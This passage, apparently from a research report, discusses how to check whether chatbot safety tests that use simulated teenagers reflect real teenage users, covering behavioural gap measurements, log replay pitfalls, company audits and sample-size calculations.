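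Even a score of 50% wouldn't prove that the messages were alike. The school pupils in the Lancaster experiments mostly failed to recognise adults, while software identified nearly all of them. Researchers should therefore give the same task to a computer. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to tell real chatbot users from simulated ones using descriptions of their behaviour. Across 24 simulators, it was right 91% to 99.6% of the time. Those users wanted help with coding or writing, and nobody has published a comparable result for distressed teenagers.

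The ethical difficulty is choosing which messages to show teenagers. Researchers can reasonably ask a 14-year-old to read messages about exams or an argument with a friend, but not a series of messages about self-harm. One of Agha's participants suggested replacing an explicit image with a written description. That could work for a picture, but describing a message would remove the wording that the teenagers are supposed to judge. Young adults could read more difficult material, although some would also find it distressing and their slang may be slightly out of date. Using real messages also raises a privacy problem, because a reader from the same school might recognise who wrote them.

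### Comparing whole collections

Researchers have to compare many simulated messages with many real ones to find out whether the simulated ones are typical. Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and each simulator then played users with the same goals in new conversations. Another model described how the real and simulated users behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour, so the researchers could compare how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

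They also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, to show how large a gap to expect between two groups of real users. A score of 0 means that two collections have the same mix of behaviour.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

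On coding, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated users and real users was about nine times the gap between two groups of real people. The model rarely produced terse, businesslike users, and it produced too many who were enthusiastic, grateful and keen to say hello and goodbye. Many of the simulators behaved similarly, so getting the same result with two of them doesn't necessarily make a test more realistic.

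Part of the gap may also come from the difference in chatbots. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model, and people may behave differently when a chatbot gives different answers.

A large gap in behaviour doesn't always make a test's failure rate wrong. As before, let *q*ₖ be the share of real conversations of type *k*, and *f*ₖ the chatbot's failure rate on that type. If *s*ₖ is the share of simulated conversations of that type, the error in the test's overall rate is the sum of

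(*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ) × *f*ₖ

over all types. If the chatbot fails equally often on every type, the errors cancel out and the test gets the right answer from the wrong mix. Otherwise, the error can't exceed *D* × (highest *f*ₖ − lowest *f*ₖ), where *D* is the share of simulated conversations that would have to change type to match the real mix. If 30% would have to change, and failure rates range from 10% to 30%, the error is at most 6 points. This assumes that the chatbot fails equally often with real and simulated users within each type, which researchers would have to check separately.

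For teenagers, this comparison requires a large collection of private conversations. Even if researchers published only totals, a person or a model would still have to process the messages. A total of one or two in an unusual group could also identify a child. Researchers would need to decide in advance what to do if a log showed that a child was in danger. Removing names protects the privacy of a teenager who donates her conversations, but makes it impossible to help her. If researchers promise to contact someone, some of the teenagers they most need to hear from may not take part.

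### Sending real opening messages

Researchers can measure the effect of an imitation more directly by comparing first messages. They would summarize the situation in a real teenager's opening message without using her words, and a tester or a model would write a new opening from that summary. The researchers would then send both openings to the same chatbot many times, from the same kind of account. People who don't know which opening led to each answer would score the answers.

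If the chatbot fails on 30% of the real openings and 20% of the imitations, the imitations make it look safer than it is. The description has to leave out anything the child didn't mention. If a girl mentioned only a sore throat, describing her as "a girl with bulimia" reveals the underlying problem to the tester.

KIDBench gives some idea of how much an opening can matter. Arif and colleagues wrote 500 questions that didn't reveal the user's age, such as "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" They added details to each that suggested the user was a child, such as a school friend's funny drawing in this example. Across 13 models, the added details raised the average score for a child-appropriate answer by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. Telling the models that the user was aged 7 to 11, without those details, raised it by 1.67. A tester who mentions school in every message may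 therefore get better answers than a child who doesn't.

No child has to talk to a chatbot in this design, but the company that runs the chatbot receives the donor's message, so her consent must cover that. Paraphrasing the message would protect her better but spoil the comparison. The design can't show what happens after the chatbot's first answer.

### Why replaying a log fails

Sending the rest of the teenager's messages in their original order can be misleading, because she wrote them in reply to a different chatbot. Suppose a chatbot once asked a girl whether she had eaten that day, and she wrote "not really". Researchers replay her log with a newer chatbot, which instead asks whether she feels safe at home. Her next message is still "not really", which now falsely suggests that she is in danger from her family.

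After the first changed reply, the log no longer shows how the teenager would respond, because she was answering the original one. This can happen even with the same model, since it picks its words partly at random. The problem also tends to get worse, because the chatbot reads each mismatched message before writing its next reply.

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by keeping the original conversation, including the old chatbot's replies, and having the new chatbot write only the next reply at each point in the log. Each of the girl's messages then still follows the reply she was answering, but the new chatbot has to continue a conversation it might never have had. If the old chatbot missed three warnings, this test shows whether the new one notices the fourth, but not whether it would have caught the first and changed the rest of the conversation.

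A simulated teenager can answer whatever the new chatbot says, as in SAFE-Teen, but researchers are then relying on an imitation again. A complete solution needs new conversations with real people. Zhou and colleagues held such conversations with adult customers and found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than real ones. Teenagers could safely do the same with harmless tasks, such as planning a birthday or complaining about a teacher. Researchers could then see whether simulated teenagers write too much or agree too readily, though the simulated teenagers might make different mistakes when imitating someone in distress.

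### Scripts written by young people

Young people could also write the test messages. Researchers might describe a 15-year-old girl who is worried about a friend, ask several teenagers what she would type, then show them a chatbot's reply and ask what she would type next. Their answers would vary, and that variety is useful if the researchers keep all the answers instead of choosing the one that sounds most teenage to an adult.

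Scripts written by teenagers would probably improve the wording more than the content. A teenager who has never hidden an eating disorder has to imagine doing so, much as an adult does. Someone who has hidden one knows more, but asking her to write as she did at her worst could be harmful. It would be safer to work with young adult volunteers who have recovered, with a clinician available, and to let them stop at any time. They would be writing from memory, so younger teenagers could check the language of the harmless passages.

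Like a replayed log, a fixed script can't cover everything a chatbot might say, even if young people write several possible replies for each point in the conversation.

### Checking real conversations inside companies

Chatbot companies can already see how their products respond to real teenagers. Belli and colleagues note that VERA-MH's scoring can run on conversations from a live product as well as on simulated ones. A company could score a random sample of conversations from under-18 accounts, test the same version of its chatbot with simulated minors, and compare the failure rates. This comparison would be the most direct evidence of whether the simulated test gives the right failure rate.

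Outside auditors would need to control the parts of the check that a company could skew in its favour. They should define a failure and decide which conversations count before anyone sees the results, because these choices affect the failure rate. Meta's 0.02% for sexual replies, for example, was calculated over replies of every kind. The auditors should also draw the sample, rescore part of it, and slip in conversations with known faults to test whether the company's scoring catches them.

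An audit would still miss children using adult accounts. Most of the children in the sample wouldn't have agreed to take part in research, and details in a conversation can identify a child without her name. Auditors could reduce the privacy risk by working on the company's own systems and taking away only totals. They would also need a procedure for responding when a child appears to be in current danger, because it would be hard to defend reading her conversation for a report months later if the company could have acted on it at the time.

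### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot fails real teenagers as often as simulated ones. If both failure rates are near 25%, estimating the difference to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 576

independent conversations in each group. That means 576 real teenagers if each gives one conversation. If each gives several, the researchers need fewer teenagers but more conversations, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

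| Conversations from each teenager | Needed if their correlation is 0.1 | Needed if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 from 576 teenagers | 576 from 576 teenagers |
| 5 | About 810 from 162 teenagers | About 1,730 from 346 teenagers |
| 31 | About 2,300 from 75 teenagers | About 9,200 from 298 teenagers |

The last row matches the donated logs behind YouthSafe, which average 31 conversations from each of 11 donors. Even with unlimited simulated conversations, the margin of error would be about 9 or 18 points, depending on the correlation, because there are so few real ones.

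Researchers need to collect even more conversations than this, because only those that involve distress count. If one in ten donated conversations involves distress, they need about 5,760 to find 576, even if each comes from a different donor. Measuring rare failures requires larger samples. Estimating the difference between two rates near 5% to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,650 relevant conversations in each group.

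Matching real opening messages with imitations requires fewer conversations, because both versions describe the same situation and the chatbot will often handle them alike. If the results within each pair have a correlation of 0.6, about 230 independent pairs give the same 5-point margin as 576 unmatched conversations in each group. Researchers could collect that many opening messages without asking any teenager for a whole chat history, so more teenagers might agree to take part.
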